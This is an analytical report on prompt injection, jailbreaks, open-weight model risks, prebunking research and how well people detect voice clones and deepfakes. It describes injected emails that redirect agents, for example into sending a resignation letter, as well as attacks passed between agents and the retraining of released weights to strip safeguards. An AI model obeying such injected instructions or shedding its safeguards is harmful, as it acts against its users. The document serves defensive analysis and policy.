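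Developers try to add the distinction between instructions and data afterwards by training models to prioritize the developer's instructions, labelling outside text as data, or looking for signs of an attack. Because the underlying technology still doesn't distinguish the two, David C thinks there is a good chance that nobody will ever mitigate prompt injection as completely as SQL injection. OpenAI reached a similar conclusion two weeks later in *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), which compared the problem to scams that target people and called it "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". The company had found that an email in a user's inbox could make the agent in its Atlas browser send the user's chief executive a resignation letter when the user had asked for an out-of-office reply.

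SQL injection caused about a decade of breaches before better defaults arrived, even though a complete fix, the parameterised query, existed. People first described the attack in the 1990s, and it peaked around 2010, when many websites still had no protection. The Record lists Sony Pictures, LinkedIn and the Indian government among the victims. David C expects a similar wave if companies build AI into most of their software without allowing for prompt injection, and this time they would have no equivalent fix.

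### Limiting what a deceived system can do

David C prefers to treat a language model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program with special privileges that someone without them tricks into using them on their behalf. Programmers can usually fix such a program, but he advises designers to assume that somebody will deceive a language model, and to ask what would happen if an attacker had direct access to every tool it can use. If the result would be unacceptable, a language model may be the wrong choice for the job.

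One rule he recommends is that a model reading someone's text should have only that person's privileges. An agent that reads email from strangers could then do only what a company would let a stranger do. The rule is simple, but The Record notes that the person who proposed it on social media admitted it would "massively limit the capabilities of AI agents".

Meta's "Agents Rule of Two" is less strict. As Help Net Security explains, an agent is dangerous when it can see private data, read untrusted content, and send information out. Under Meta's rule, an agent may have two of these powers but needs a person's approval to use all three. It could summarise a stranger's email alongside the user's private files, as long as it could not send anything without asking. The rule depends on the person reading each approval request, and someone who approves dozens a day may stop reading them.

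Governments have turned this kind of advice into guidance. The security agencies of the United States, the UK, Australia, Canada and New Zealand told organisations to introduce agents in stages, monitor them closely and keep people in charge (Edwards, 2026, *US, Allies Issue Joint Guidance on Agentic AI System Security*). By August the NCSC was also urging sandboxing, or running agents in a closed-off environment (Mascellino, 2026, *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*).

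Limiting an agent's powers can stop attacks that filters miss. David C warns against relying on software that blocks known malicious phrases, because attackers can rephrase an attack endlessly. If an agent has no ability to send money, an attacker cannot make it do so by rewording the request. A company can therefore protect itself after hearing only the general warning, without knowing any working attack.

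### Restoring the separation, and what it costs

David C's argument is about the model itself. Engineers can still build a separation into the software around it, and he cites CaMeL, an early attempt by researchers at Google and ETH Zurich. CaMeL uses two models. One receives only the user's request and writes a short program setting out the steps to take. The other reads the emails and web pages but cannot use any tools. Ordinary software then runs the program, tracks where each piece of data came from, and blocks any action that breaks a security policy. Hidden instructions in an email can distort a summary or affect which of the planned steps the program takes, but they cannot add a step.

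Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, tested the CaMeL defense on five models in a setting where one agent assigns work to several others. Across 949 attacked tasks per model, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL and 0.2% with it. In every attack that still worked, one agent passed on text from a poisoned source, and the next agent received it as an instruction from its own user. Protecting each agent separately did not protect the whole system. When the researchers made agents send such text through a separate channel, no attack succeeded.

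This security made the agents less useful. On a different set of 112 tasks, CaMeL reduced the success rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. The separate channel lowered the average by another 3.2 points. The two strongest models also had the least to gain from protection, because without it GPT-5.5 had resisted every attack in the tests and Fable 5 all but 1.5%. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against concluding that such models are safe, because attackers who adapt their methods have broken every leading model in large-scale tests. A company would give up some usefulness to protect against attacks that the benchmark does not contain. That may be worthwhile for an agent that makes payments but not for one that only summarises news.

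With defences like CaMeL, smaller models lose much more of their ability to complete ordinary tasks. *CapLite* (Xu, Liu and Nakayama, 2026) tested 15 open-weight models, 13 of them small. The models completed 59.4% of ordinary tasks without protection and 24.9% with CaMeL, partly because small models often failed to write a program that would run. The paper's own defence, also called CapLite, uses ordinary code to set the rules. The model must commit to every action that changes something before it reads any outside text, and the code rejects any recipient, amount or web address that the user did not state. With CapLite, the models completed 28.1% of ordinary tasks.

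| | Ordinary tasks completed | Successful attacks out of 13,935 |
|---|---|---|
| **No protection** | 59.4% | 2,322 |
| **CaMeL** | 24.9% | 20 |
| **CapLite** | 28.1% | 0 |

CapLite's zero covers only actions. An attacker can still influence the wording of a message or the agent's final answer.

The lost usefulness affects the case for publishing because it determines how many companies adopt the protection. Suppose a design stops 99% of attacks and is available immediately. The break-even multiplier is only 1.11 if a tenth of companies adopt it, and nearly 2 if half do.

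Changing the model itself might reduce its usefulness less. Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025), in *ASIDE*, rotate the numbers that represent data tokens inside the model, so that it represents data and instructions differently from the start. They report better separation without any loss of performance. *SecPO* (2026) describes a training method against injected instructions that resists adaptive attackers better than the previous best method, also without making the model less useful. Companies would have little reason to refuse such improvements, but Peters-Gill and colleagues point out that defences generally give no firm guarantee when they rely on what a model has learned.

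No separation of instructions from data helps much when a user wants the agent to follow whatever instructions its documents contain. OpenAI advises against requests such as "review my emails and take whatever action is needed", although many people would like to hand over this kind of chore.

### Safeguards that people talk their way round

Developers also train models to refuse dangerous requests, but people keep finding jailbreaks that get past the refusals. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), written with guidance from over 100 experts, found that developers had made their safeguards harder to bypass but that attackers "still succeed at a high rate". It also found that progress against the most determined attackers had been slow.

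A company that runs its own model can respond quickly to new attacks. OpenAI built an automated attacker that searches for prompt injections. The company trains its Atlas agent to resist the ones that work, then sends the improved version to every user. Like a software patch, the update goes out quickly and widely, but it does not remove the weakness. OpenAI expects attackers to keep adapting and gives no figure for how long a repair lasts.

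The break-even multiplier depends heavily on how long repairs last. Suppose a developer takes a month to make a repair that stops 90% of attacks, and attackers find a way round it three months later. Over three years, one such repair raises the multiplier only to 1.08. If the developer repeats the cycle throughout the three years, the multiplier is about 3.1. Private notice is therefore still useful for a weakness that keeps coming back, provided the developer keeps repairing it. A deadline that assumes one final repair is poorly suited to such weaknesses.

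Telling only one developer about a jailbreak may not be enough, because a jailbreak found on one model can work on others. Bengio and colleagues warn that attackers may use open-weight models to find flaws in similar closed models, whose weights the developer keeps private. Closed models are harder to probe directly because the company that runs them can watch for suspicious use. Before publishing a jailbreak, a researcher should therefore at least test it on other leading models and tell the developer of any model it works on.

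OpenAI thinks it can stay ahead of attackers partly because its automated attacker has access to the model's reasoning, which outsiders never see. But when a model's weights are open, outsiders can study it as closely as its developer can.

### Open weights cannot be recalled

When a company repairs a model it runs itself, every user gets the repair. A company that has released a model's weights can publish a better version, but the old one stays on the computers of everyone who downloaded it. Websites that host models can delete their copies. Bengio and colleagues think this deters many casual misusers, but a motivated person can find another copy.

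Whether a new version helps depends on who runs the old one. A hospital using an open-weight model that strangers can manipulate through prompt injection has strong reason to install the improved version. If a criminal uses the model to write malware, though, they will keep the old version. For that use of the model, the share of targets using the fix in the break-even calculation is zero, and the multiplier is exactly 1.

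Safeguards don't change this much, because anyone with the model's weights can retrain it to drop them. Özcan and colleagues add that users sometimes weaken a model's safeguards by accident when they adapt it to a new purpose, and that standard tests often miss the change. Licence terms that forbid misuse are also hard to enforce.

Removing harmful material from the training data seems to remain more effective after release than defences added after training. According to Bengio and colleagues, it can be ten times as effective at preventing people from later retraining the model for harm, though it may also remove useful knowledge. A developer has to do this before training the model, so a problem reported after release comes too late to prompt it.

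Telling the developer of an open-weight model about a flaw is therefore most useful before the weights are released. Outside testers with early access can still persuade the company to delay the release, filter the training data again or keep the weights private. After release, the developer can use a report to improve the next model and to warn companies whose products inherit the current model's flaws, though it may not know who all of them are. Waiting 60 or 90 days to publish gives the developer time to do this but doesn't fix the copies criminals already have. If the research describes a way to misuse the model itself, publishing it at the end of the waiting period is no safer than publishing it at the start.

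### When the danger is that the model works

A harmful capability is different because the developer may have nothing to repair. The developer can still refuse some requests, restrict who uses the model, or decline to release it, as Anthropic did at first with Claude Mythos Preview. These measures do not remove the capability from other companies' models. Özcan and colleagues observe that one company can freely publish a model with minimal testing, even if another company would consider that model too dangerous to release openly.

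Bengio and colleagues estimated in February 2026 that the best closed models were less than a year ahead of the best open-weight models on prominent benchmarks. Their chart, which uses 2025 data from the research organisation Epoch AI, shows a gap of about a year. In 2024, Epoch AI had put the gap at 5 to 22 months, depending on the task. These figures measure general ability across many tests, so the gap for a particular dangerous skill could be shorter or longer. Anthropic's forecast of how long rivals would take to match Mythos Preview was similar to these estimates.

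A delay of this length is only slightly useful. In the social case above, with an attack multiplier of 3, withholding a capability for 6 months reduces harm over three years by about 5% compared with releasing it at once, and withholding it for 12 months reduces harm by about 17%. The benefit would be greater if defenders used the time to prepare, which these figures do not assume.

Developers often defend a release by arguing that it adds little harm because similar models are already available. Bengio and colleagues accept that measuring this marginal risk is reasonable, but warn that small increases add up. If ten releases in a row each made attacks 5% more frequent, each would stay under the 7% limit for the social weakness, but together they would make attacks 63% more frequent. A company that assesses only its own release will miss the total, so a regulator or an outside evaluator has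 to track it.

### Who can use the information

A general warning is most useful to companies that deploy agents, because they decide what an agent may read and whom it may contact, and they can change both without waiting for the model's developer. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that separately protected agents can still deceive each other. This finding is useful to a company that has bought several protected agents and might otherwise believe that the combination is safe.

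Buyers need results for named products, including how many legitimate tasks each one completes. In Xu and colleagues' tests, a defence called DRIFT stopped every attack on four models, but those models completed fewer than 10% of their tasks when under attack. They were safe mainly because they did so little, so a buyer who saw only the attack figures would have chosen badly. David C advises buyers to distrust any product whose maker claims to "stop" prompt injection, and published tests would make such claims easier to challenge.

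Regulators need information about a model before its release, especially if its weights will be open. The most useful test is on a version with its safeguards deliberately removed, because criminals will be able to use the model in that state. OpenAI ran such a test on the open-weight models it released in August 2025 and reported that the retrained versions did not reach its thresholds for high capability. A regulator could reasonably ask an outside laboratory to repeat the test, since OpenAI was assessing its own models.

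Publishing the exact wording of an attack that works on current models mostly helps attackers, since researchers can send it to developers privately. Publishing instructions for stripping the safeguards from released weights is worse, because the developer cannot respond at all. Researchers who need strong attacks to test their defences can get them through tiered access. OpenAI published its example of the resignation letter only after it had trained the Atlas agent against that kind of attack, so the attack was already less useful by the time readers learned what could go wrong.

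Announcing a harmful capability helps people who can prepare for it, but it may also encourage rivals to copy it. The announcement is more useful if it includes an estimate of when others will have the capability. A bank that learns only that software can imitate its customers may put the problem off, but it can plan for a date if it also learns that criminals will probably have the software within a year.

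## Prebunking: how well training people in advance protects them

A warning about a new kind of fraud protects people only if it helps them judge the next message better. Psychologists have tested whether short lessons given in advance improve that judgement. Most of their experiments involve false news rather than fraud, but they give some idea of how much a warning can achieve when the vulnerability can't be patched.

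### A warning and a weakened example

In the 1960s the psychologist William McGuire suggested that people could build up resistance to persuasion much as a body exposed to a weakened germ in a vaccine builds up resistance to a disease. He gave students weak arguments against beliefs they had never had to defend, along with replies to those arguments, to prepare them for stronger attacks. According to PBS's *How prebunking can fight fast-moving vaccine lies*, the psychologist Sander van der Linden came across this work more than fifty years later. He and others have since applied it to online misinformation, under the names inoculation and prebunking.

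A prebunking lesson warns people that somebody may try to mislead them, then shows them a weakened example and explains what is wrong with it. *Inoculating Against Fake News About COVID-19* describes a study in which participants learned that some political actors try to mislead people about climate change, and read facts rebutting the misleading claims before seeing the claims themselves. The lesson partly protected them. Fact-checks come after the false claim, and *Misinformation interventions and online sharing behaviour* points out that fact-checks on social media often fail to reach the people who most need them.

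A lesson can deal with one claim or with a technique that many claims share. In *Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation*, Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues (2025) used a claim-based lesson about a misleading petition that suggests scientists disagree about the causes of global warming. Readers of that lesson are better prepared for the petition but not necessarily for a false story about vaccines. A technique-based lesson might explain the false dichotomy, which presents two options as if there were no others. One experiment used the example "People are either part of the solution or they are part of the problem."

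Technique-based lessons are better suited to AI-generated false claims. A text generator can produce new claims faster than anyone can refute them, but many will use familiar tricks, so the teacher does not need to know the claims in advance. The drawback is that honest people use some of the same techniques. Someone who has learned to distrust frightening reports may wrongly reject a true one about a dangerous medicine.

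### Videos in the laboratory and online

The best-known test of technique-based lessons is by Roozenbeek, van der Linden and colleagues (2022), in *Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media*. They made five cartoons of about 90 seconds, each on one manipulation technique: emotionally manipulative language, incoherent arguments, false dichotomies, scapegoating or personal attacks. In six experiments with 6,464 Americans, half the participants watched one of the cartoons and half watched a video about freezer burn. Everyone then rated ten invented social media posts, some using the technique and others neutral versions of similar posts.

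In the first five experiments, the average person who watched a cartoon was better at recognising the techniques than 61% to 75% of the control group, depending on the cartoon. The cartoons had a smaller effect on people's ability to tell trustworthy posts from untrustworthy ones. The average viewer did better at this than 54% to 63% of the control group, and for the scapegoating cartoon the difference could have been chance.

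Roozenbeek and colleagues then ran two of the cartoons as YouTube advertisements, which reached about 5.4 million Americans. Some 967,000 of them (18%) watched for at least 30 seconds. Within a day, a random 30% of these viewers saw a single headline and a question about which technique it used. Viewers recognised the technique about 5% more often than similar users who had not seen a cartoon. This effect was slightly smaller than the minimum the researchers had decided in advance to treat as meaningful.

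A more recent campaign on Instagram had a much larger effect. Van der Linden, Louison-Lavoy and colleagues (2026), in *Prebunking misinformation techniques in social media feeds*, showed a 19-second video about emotional manipulation to 375,597 British users aged 18 to 34, and later asked some of them to identify the manipulation in an invented headline. Of those who had seen the video, 60% answered correctly, compared with 38% of a control group. Five months later the figures were 66% and 44%, so the gap was still 22 points.

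There are several reasons to be cautious about this result. Google's Jigsaw unit funded the campaign and helped design the video. Instagram did not allow proper random assignment, and the researchers polled only those viewers who had watched at least half the video. To get 403 answers from each group, they targeted 188,137 users in the control group but only 45,285 who had seen the video. The viewers were about four times as likely to answer, and probably included more people interested in the subject. The question had only two possible answers, and the control group did worse than guessing, which suggests that the wording may have confused people.

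Both online tests also asked people directly about manipulation, which doesn't happen when they scroll through a feed. Wang, Phillips and colleagues (2025), in *Limited effectiveness of psychological inoculation against misinformation in a social media feed*, accept that inoculation helps people recognise a technique when a researcher asks about it, but question whether people spot it unprompted. Their title indicates that the benefit in a feed was limited.

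### Better judgement or more doubt

Other researchers have used games. In *Bad News*, which Roozenbeek and van der Linden developed, the player acts as someone who creates and spreads misinformation, and learns six common techniques by using mild versions of them. In a 2020 experiment, Basol and colleagues asked 196 people to rate 18 false tweets and 3 true ones before and after playing either *Bad News* or Tetris. Those who played *Bad News* believed the false tweets less afterward.

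But that could happen for two very different reasons. Suppose people rate how much they believe a set of claims from 1 to 7, and then take one of two courses.

| | True claims | False claims | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No course** | 5.0 | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| **Course that spreads doubt** | 4.5 | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| **Course that improves discernment** | 5.0 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

Both courses reduce belief in false claims by half a point, so they would get the same score on a test that used only false claims. But only one improves what psychologists call discernment, the ability to tell true from false, while the other makes people doubt everything a little more. The YouTube and Instagram tests used only manipulative headlines, so their results can't be used to distinguish these effects.

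General doubt is harmful because most messages are true. If 95 of every 100 messages a person receives are true, a course that makes them reject an extra tenth of everything leads them to reject 19 true messages for each false one it stops.

*Mixed News about the Bad News Game* (Graham, Skov and colleagues, 2023) checked for this by repeating the 2020 experiment with more true tweets. Four teams of undergraduates at the University of Victoria in Canada each ran their own version, with 353 participants in all. Players again believed the false tweets less, by 0.58 standard deviations, but they also believed the true tweets less, by 0.51. They did not get better at telling the two apart, and a statistical comparison favoured "no effect" by about eight to one. The participants were students at a single university, and three quarters of the tweets were false, which may have encouraged suspicion.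 Even so, the experiment shows that when a study includes few true items, researchers can easily mistake general doubt for skill at spotting falsehoods. An earlier reanalysis of several game experiments had reached the same conclusion.

Inoculation researchers replied with a much larger reanalysis. In *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation*, Simchon, Zipori and colleagues (2025) combined 33 experiments with a total of 37,025 participants. They separated people's ability to tell true information from false from their general tendency to answer "false". Games and videos both improved this ability, and neither made people more suspicious overall. Stafford, in *Helping people spot misinformation*, calls this a direct rebuttal to the earlier reanalysis, which covered only eight studies.

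Van der Linden co-wrote the paper and helped to create both the videos and *Bad News*, so an independent reanalysis would be more reassuring. But other evidence also suggests that inoculation need not make people doubt true information. *Psychological Inoculation for Credibility Assessment, Sharing Intention, and Discernment of Misinformation*, which combined 42 studies, found that inoculation made false information less credible and true information slightly more credible, although it did not reliably reduce people's intention to share false information. In *Psychological inoculation strategies to fight climate disinformation across 12 countries*, one lesson made people slightly better at rejecting false statements that argued for delaying climate action, without changing how they judged true ones.

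The average over 33 experiments does not show that every lesson works, and *Bad News* in its ordinary form may be one of the weaker ones. The title of a later paper by Leder, Schellinger and colleagues, *Feedback Exercises Boost Discernment of Misinformation for Gamified Inoculation Interventions*, suggests letting players practise and telling them whether they were right. Campaign planners can test whether their own lesson works by including plenty of true items in the test.

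### How quickly the lesson fades

A prebunking lesson works only while people remember it. Maertens and colleagues measured how quickly the benefit fades in five experiments with 11,759 participants. They tested people right after a lesson, or about 10 or 30 days later, and gave some of them a booster lesson in between.

The claim-based lesson about the petition worked well at first. Without the lesson, reading the petition lowered people's estimate of how many climate scientists agree that humans are causing global warming from 84% to 80%. People who read the lesson before the petition raised their estimate from 85% to 92%. Compared with the control group, the effect was 0.74 standard deviations at the start, 0.38 after 8 days and 0.28 after 29 days. With a booster lesson on day 8, the effect on day 29 was 0.48, though the difference between one lesson and two could have been due to chance.

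*Bad News* began with a similar effect, 0.78 standard deviations, but after 9 days this had fallen to 0.24 and was no longer statistically significant. A booster game did not clearly restore it. Video did better. In the last video experiment, viewers still had an advantage after 30 days without a booster, and a 30-second version worked as well as one nearly two minutes long, according to Faunalytics' research summary, *Memory Boosters Help Misinformation Inoculation Last Longer*. In every format, protection fell the most in the first few days.

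How much people remembered of a lesson best predicted how long it protected them. Their motivation to resist misinformation mattered less, and in the petition experiment the booster improved memory but not motivation. A public warning is therefore likely to protect people for longer if later messages repeat what to look for rather than how serious the danger is.

The effect on Instagram lasted five months without weakening, which is hard to reconcile with this. Van der Linden and colleagues suggest that a short lesson on a single technique is easier to remember. They also acknowledge that more motivated users may have answered the later poll, and they do not know whether any of the same people answered both polls.

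### A briefing on persuasion strategies

All of these lessons teach a few techniques that researchers chose. Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism*, tried to use evidence to decide what to teach. They used a language model to label the persuasion tactics in 214,646 fact-checked claims in 51 languages, and sorted the tactics into 13 groups. Appeals to authority and appeals to emotion each appeared in about 65% of claims. Conspiracy theories, fabrication and fear tended to appear together.

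In July 2026 they tested a briefing based on these patterns on 749 American adults. Each participant received one of five treatments at random:

- no briefing
- a reminder that a persuasion strategy does not make a claim false
- an accuracy prompt, which asked whether a claim was accurate to the best of their knowledge
- a briefing on the 13 groups, with three practice claims and feedback
- the full briefing, which combined the 13 groups with the reminder

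Participants then rated 7 true claims and 13 false claims written by AI on a scale from 1 to 7. Before collecting the data, Guo and colleagues had registered the gap between the two average ratings as their main measure.

| | True claims | False claims | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No briefing** | 5.08 | 3.03 | 2.05 |
| **Reminder only** | 5.08 | 3.12 | 1.96 |
| **Accuracy prompt** | 5.09 | 2.92 | 2.17 |
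| **13 groups** | 5.09 | 2.94 | 2.15 |
| **Full briefing** | 5.08 | 2.80 | 2.28 |

The full briefing widened the gap by 0.23 points compared with no briefing, but the difference was not statistically significant. The plausible range is from a loss of 0.12 to a gain of 0.58, so the experiment neither showed an average benefit nor ruled out a useful one, and the paper's title overstates the certainty of this result.

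The briefing did help with claims on unfamiliar topics, where the gap widened by 0.42 points, against 0.04 on familiar ones. Guo and colleagues had planned this comparison, and the difference was very unlikely to be chance. This may be because people who know nothing about a subject have little to go on except how a claim is worded. The result is encouraging for the case that matters most here, a new attack that nobody has yet checked. But the gain on unfamiliar claims could be as small as 0.03 points, and participants rated their familiarity after the briefing, which might have affected those ratings.

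Average belief in true claims hardly changed, so there was no sign that the training made people more doubtful in general. But the experiment could have missed a fall of about 0.2 points, nearly as large as the fall in belief in false claims. Because people see far more true messages than false ones in ordinary life, a fall that small could cancel much of the benefit.

The briefing was also demanding. Although all participants were taking part for pay, about 15% of those assigned to either version with the 13 groups dropped out, compared with 8% of the others, so the people who finished may have been more patient than average. Guo and colleagues did not test whether the benefit lasted.

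The same briefing had a much larger effect on a language model that rated claims while playing the part of American survey respondents. It widened the model's gap by 1.29 points, from 0.77 to 2.06. The reminder mattered for a second model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which rated true claims lower when it received the 13 groups without it. A platform that screens posts with a model could add such a briefing for every user at once. That is closer to a patch than anything the platform could teach its users, though it would not help with a private telephone call.

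### Giving the same lesson to an attacker

A prebunking lesson tells everyone how manipulation works, including people who want to use it. Guo and colleagues therefore tested how much their findings would help an attacker. They had a language model write 2,000 false claims about 20 events, some with no guidance and the rest with increasing amounts of information about persuasion strategies. People simulated by a language model then rated how believable the claims were.

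Telling the model which strategies tend to appear together raised the average believability of its claims from 2.68 without guidance to 2.94. False and misleading claims that had circulated about the same events were still more believable, averaging 3.13. When the simulated raters received the full briefing, their belief in all the generated claims fell by 0.60 on average. The most convincing claims then scored 0.32 lower than unguided claims had scored with unbriefed raters.

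So the defence outweighed the help to attackers, but only among simulated raters who had all received it. Guo and colleagues chose not to show people so many deliberately persuasive falsehoods. The briefing affected human participants in the other experiment far less than it affected the model, lowering their belief in false claims by only 0.23 points. If people found the improved claims as convincing as the simulated raters did, the briefing would roughly cancel the attacker's 0.26-point gain among those who read it, and everyone else would be worse off. If the briefing had the YouTube campaign's 18% reach, average belief in false claims would rise by about 0.22 points.

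That estimate is pessimistic because it assumes attackers did not already know these tactics. Guo and colleagues collected the tactics from claims that had circulated, and note that they are already widely used. They worry that an organised list makes the tactics easier to apply.

They responded by sharing the labelled claims, the prompts for generating falsehoods and the 2,000 generated claims only with researchers whose requests they approve. But they are also withholding the text of the briefings, which is the defence itself. Researchers can keep a briefing private while they study it, but not while teaching it to millions of people. The paper's supplement also prints the full list of 48 strategies from which they built the 13 groups, with definitions. Giving the model that list produced the largest single increase in believability, so an attacker could get much of the benefit without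 requesting the restricted material.

Ordinary prebunking videos probably carry less risk. Each uses a silly example to explain one familiar trick, such as appealing to fear, that capable attackers probably already know.

### How much protection to expect

The break-even calculation uses e, the share of attacks that a fix stops. None of these experiments measured attacks, so any value for e is a guess. On Instagram, wrong answers fell from 62% to 40%, a reduction of about 35%. In Guo and colleagues' experiment, belief in false claims, measured from the bottom of the scale, fell by about 11%. If harm fell in the same proportion, e would be between 0.11 and 0.35.

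Reach is the larger problem. If the share of people who use the lesson (c) is 0.18, as it was among people YouTube showed the cartoons to, even a perfect lesson would stop less than the 20% of attacks assumed in the social case. But reach is cheap. Each view cost about five cents, so 100 million views would cost about $5 million.

The delay t is short, since a team can make and distribute a 19-second video within weeks. But the calculation assumes that a fix keeps working once it is in use, and the effect of a lesson fades. The table below shows the break-even multiplier over three years if 18% of people watch a video, there is no delay, and the effect halves every month. The monthly halving is an assumption. The petition lesson lost half its effect in about a week, while the Instagram video apparently lost none in five months.

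| | Effect never fades | People watch every month | People watch once |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Lesson stops 35% of attacks** | 1.07 | 1.05 | 1.00 |
| **Lesson stops 11% of attacks** | 1.02 | 1.01 | 1.00 |

A single campaign whose effect fades at this rate does almost nothing to offset a rise in attacks over three years. It is still worth running against a trick that criminals already use, since it may protect some people for a few weeks. A video shown just before an election could have most of its effect while people still remember it.

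An employer is much better placed than a public campaign because it can require all its clerks to watch a video every month, which brings c close to 1. If the effect halved each month and returned to full strength with each viewing, the break-even multiplier would be about 1.3 for the stronger lesson and 1.09 for the weaker one. Families have nobody to schedule their training, so they depend on public campaigns, which most of them will skip.

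## Warning people about cloned voices, deepfakes and persuasive chatbots

Prebunking teaches people to notice tricks in what a message claims. It helps much less against a cloned voice, because a scammer posing as a daughter who needs emergency money can use much the same words the real daughter would. A fake video may contain no manipulative argument, and a persuasive chatbot may say nothing false. Warnings can encourage people to look and listen more carefully, or to change what they do however convincing a message seems. Most experiments have tested the first approach, with discouraging results.

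### How often people spot a fake

Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, cloned the voices of 220 people with ElevenLabs, a commercial service that offers instant cloning for as little as $5 a month. They played short clips to 604 listeners, about half of whom heard pairs of clips and judged whether the same person was speaking in both. When one clip was real and the other was a clone of the same speaker, the typical listener judged that both were the same person in 83% of pairs. Listeners rarely confused two real people with similar voices (11% of pairs), so they were not simply answering "same person" every time.

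The other listeners heard one clip at a time and judged whether it was real or AI-generated. They correctly identified 61% of the clones and 67% of the real voices, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. If 95 of every 100 urgent calls were real, someone who relied on this skill over the telephone would wrongly reject about 31 honest callers and catch 3 of the 5 fakes.

These listeners did not know the speakers, so a mother might do better with her own daughter's voice. But *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* (2026) describes a study in which listeners correctly recognised a clone of a professor they knew only 37% of the time. Many of the other studies it reviews found accuracy between 60% and 80%. Some of the higher scores probably reflect older cloning software, since Barrington and colleagues note that three earlier studies, with scores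 of 70% to 80%, did not use the best commercial tools. A meta-analysis cited in *The Voiceprint Fallacy* (2026) put average accuracy for audio at 62%, but it used only eight results and the plausible range is wide.

Scam calls may be harder still. In *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026), 22 people heard 16 clips from telephone-scam scenarios and were right 37.5% of the time, worse than guessing. They could hardly tell AI voices from human ones and leaned slightly towards calling a voice human. This would produce a score below half if most of the clips were fake, so the low figure may partly reflect the choice of clips. The lean is probably real, since *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* also found that listeners were biased towards calling clones human.

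People do little better with video. In *Sure Enough to Share?*, Xue, Qian and colleagues (2026) showed 973 American adults 18 silent clips of everyday scenes, half of them made with Sora 2, Veo 3 or Midjourney. Participants identified 62.5% correctly. In *Synthetic Realities*, Sarfraz, Karim and Kim (2025) found a similar average of 60% among 87 viewers. Those viewers spotted 79% of the clips that software had animated from a still image, but only 43% of those that Veo 3 had made from a written description. They also mistook real nature footage for AI slightly more than half the time. The study used only six clips of each type, so the exact figures depend heavily on which clips the researchers chose.

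Text gives people even fewer clues. Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026), in *Eroding the Truth-Default*, collected 918 ratings of short news items from 154 people. On average, participants rated AI-written and human-written items about equally likely to be machine-written. The models included GPT-4 and Llama 2, which are now old, but text from newer models is unlikely to be easier to spot.

Before they saw any videos, Xue and colleagues' participants predicted that they would get 62% right, almost exactly the true figure. But they ranked themselves about 13 places too high in an imagined group of 100 Americans. People who used AI tools more, or who rated their own AI literacy highly, were more overconfident. Those who were overconfident in their answers were also more willing to share the videos. This is only a correlation, but it is a reason to worry about lessons that raise people's confidence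 without improving their accuracy.

### Training eyes and ears

Lessons can improve people's eye for fake images, at least briefly. Geissler, Robertson and Feuerriegel (2025), in *Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment*, divided 1,200 Americans between a control group and five short lessons:

- written tips on common errors, such as merged fingers or impossible shadows
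- the same tips with an example image for each
- a game in which players clicked on the error
- ten practice images with feedback
- an explanation of how image generators work

Afterwards the control group recognised 61% of fake images. The written tips raised this to 69% and the tips with examples to 74%, while the other three lessons made no clear difference. Two weeks later the group that had seen the examples was only 5 points ahead of the control group, which could have been chance. When Geissler and colleagues repeated the experiment with 600 new people, the group that saw the examples led by 13 points at first and by a statistically significant 9 points after two weeks.

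Geissler and colleagues also report that the lessons did not make people more suspicious of real images, but their evidence is weaker than they suggest. In the first experiment, people who had seen the illustrated tips recognised 80% of the real images, against 84% in the control group. The difference could be chance, but the test was too imprecise to rule out a true drop in accuracy. If 95 of every 100 images people saw were real, a 4-point drop would mean they rejected about six real images for each extra fake they caught. In the second experiment, the illustrated tips did not lower accuracy on real images, but the game lowered it from 83% to 75%.

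A larger problem is that the tips describe mistakes made by particular image generators. Geissler and colleagues made most of their examples with DALL-E 3, which sometimes drew hands badly. Once generators draw hands well, the tip about hands stops working, and someone who remembers it may take a normal hand as a sign that the picture is real. Teachers can update the lesson, but they have to reach everyone again each time.

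Hearing seems harder to train than sight. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech*, asked 30 Mandarin speakers to tell human sentences from cloned ones before and after a 12-minute session of recordings labelled "human" or "AI". The listeners did poorly at first and hardly improved. However, their brain activity began to differ between the two kinds of speech within a fraction of a second, so longer training might eventually help. The session also included no practice or feedback, and at least one other study has found that training improves detection of cloned voices. But families will not do hours of listening exercises, and even if they did, the software may have improved by the time they finished.

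Phishing, in which criminals send emails that trick people into giving away passwords or money, is the form of deception that people have been trained against the longest. For *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025) sent ten simulated phishing campaigns to more than 19,500 employees of an American healthcare organisation over eight months. Employees randomly assigned to training failed less often than untrained ones, but by less than two percentage points. Staff who had recently completed the compulsory annual course did no better than those who had taken it long before. Training may have helped so little mainly because most people spent very little time on the material.

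This trial concerned emails, which usually contain some clue, such as a strange web address. Cloned voices contain fewer clues. In the small test with scam calls, people who had already had some phishing education got only about 6 of the 16 clips right, much like everyone else.

### Labelling a fake

A platform or newspaper can warn people about a particular fake so that they don't have to spot it themselves. *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (Clark and Lewandowsky, 2026) reports three experiments, with 673 people in total, that tested such warnings. Participants watched a deepfake of someone appearing to confess to a crime or a moral offence, and some of them first read a warning that the video was fake. The videos still influenced people who had read the warning.

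*Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* found that a warning had a modest effect but was unlikely to eliminate the video's influence. In one experiment, the warning worked better when researchers had presented the person in the video as highly credible, which is mildly encouraging for public figures with good reputations. The warning appeared alone on the screen for at least five seconds. Labels on social media are usually small and easy to miss, so they may be less effective.

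These results matter for AI regulation because many legislative proposals rely on transparency. Labels reduce but do not eliminate the harm from fakes, and criminals will not label theirs.

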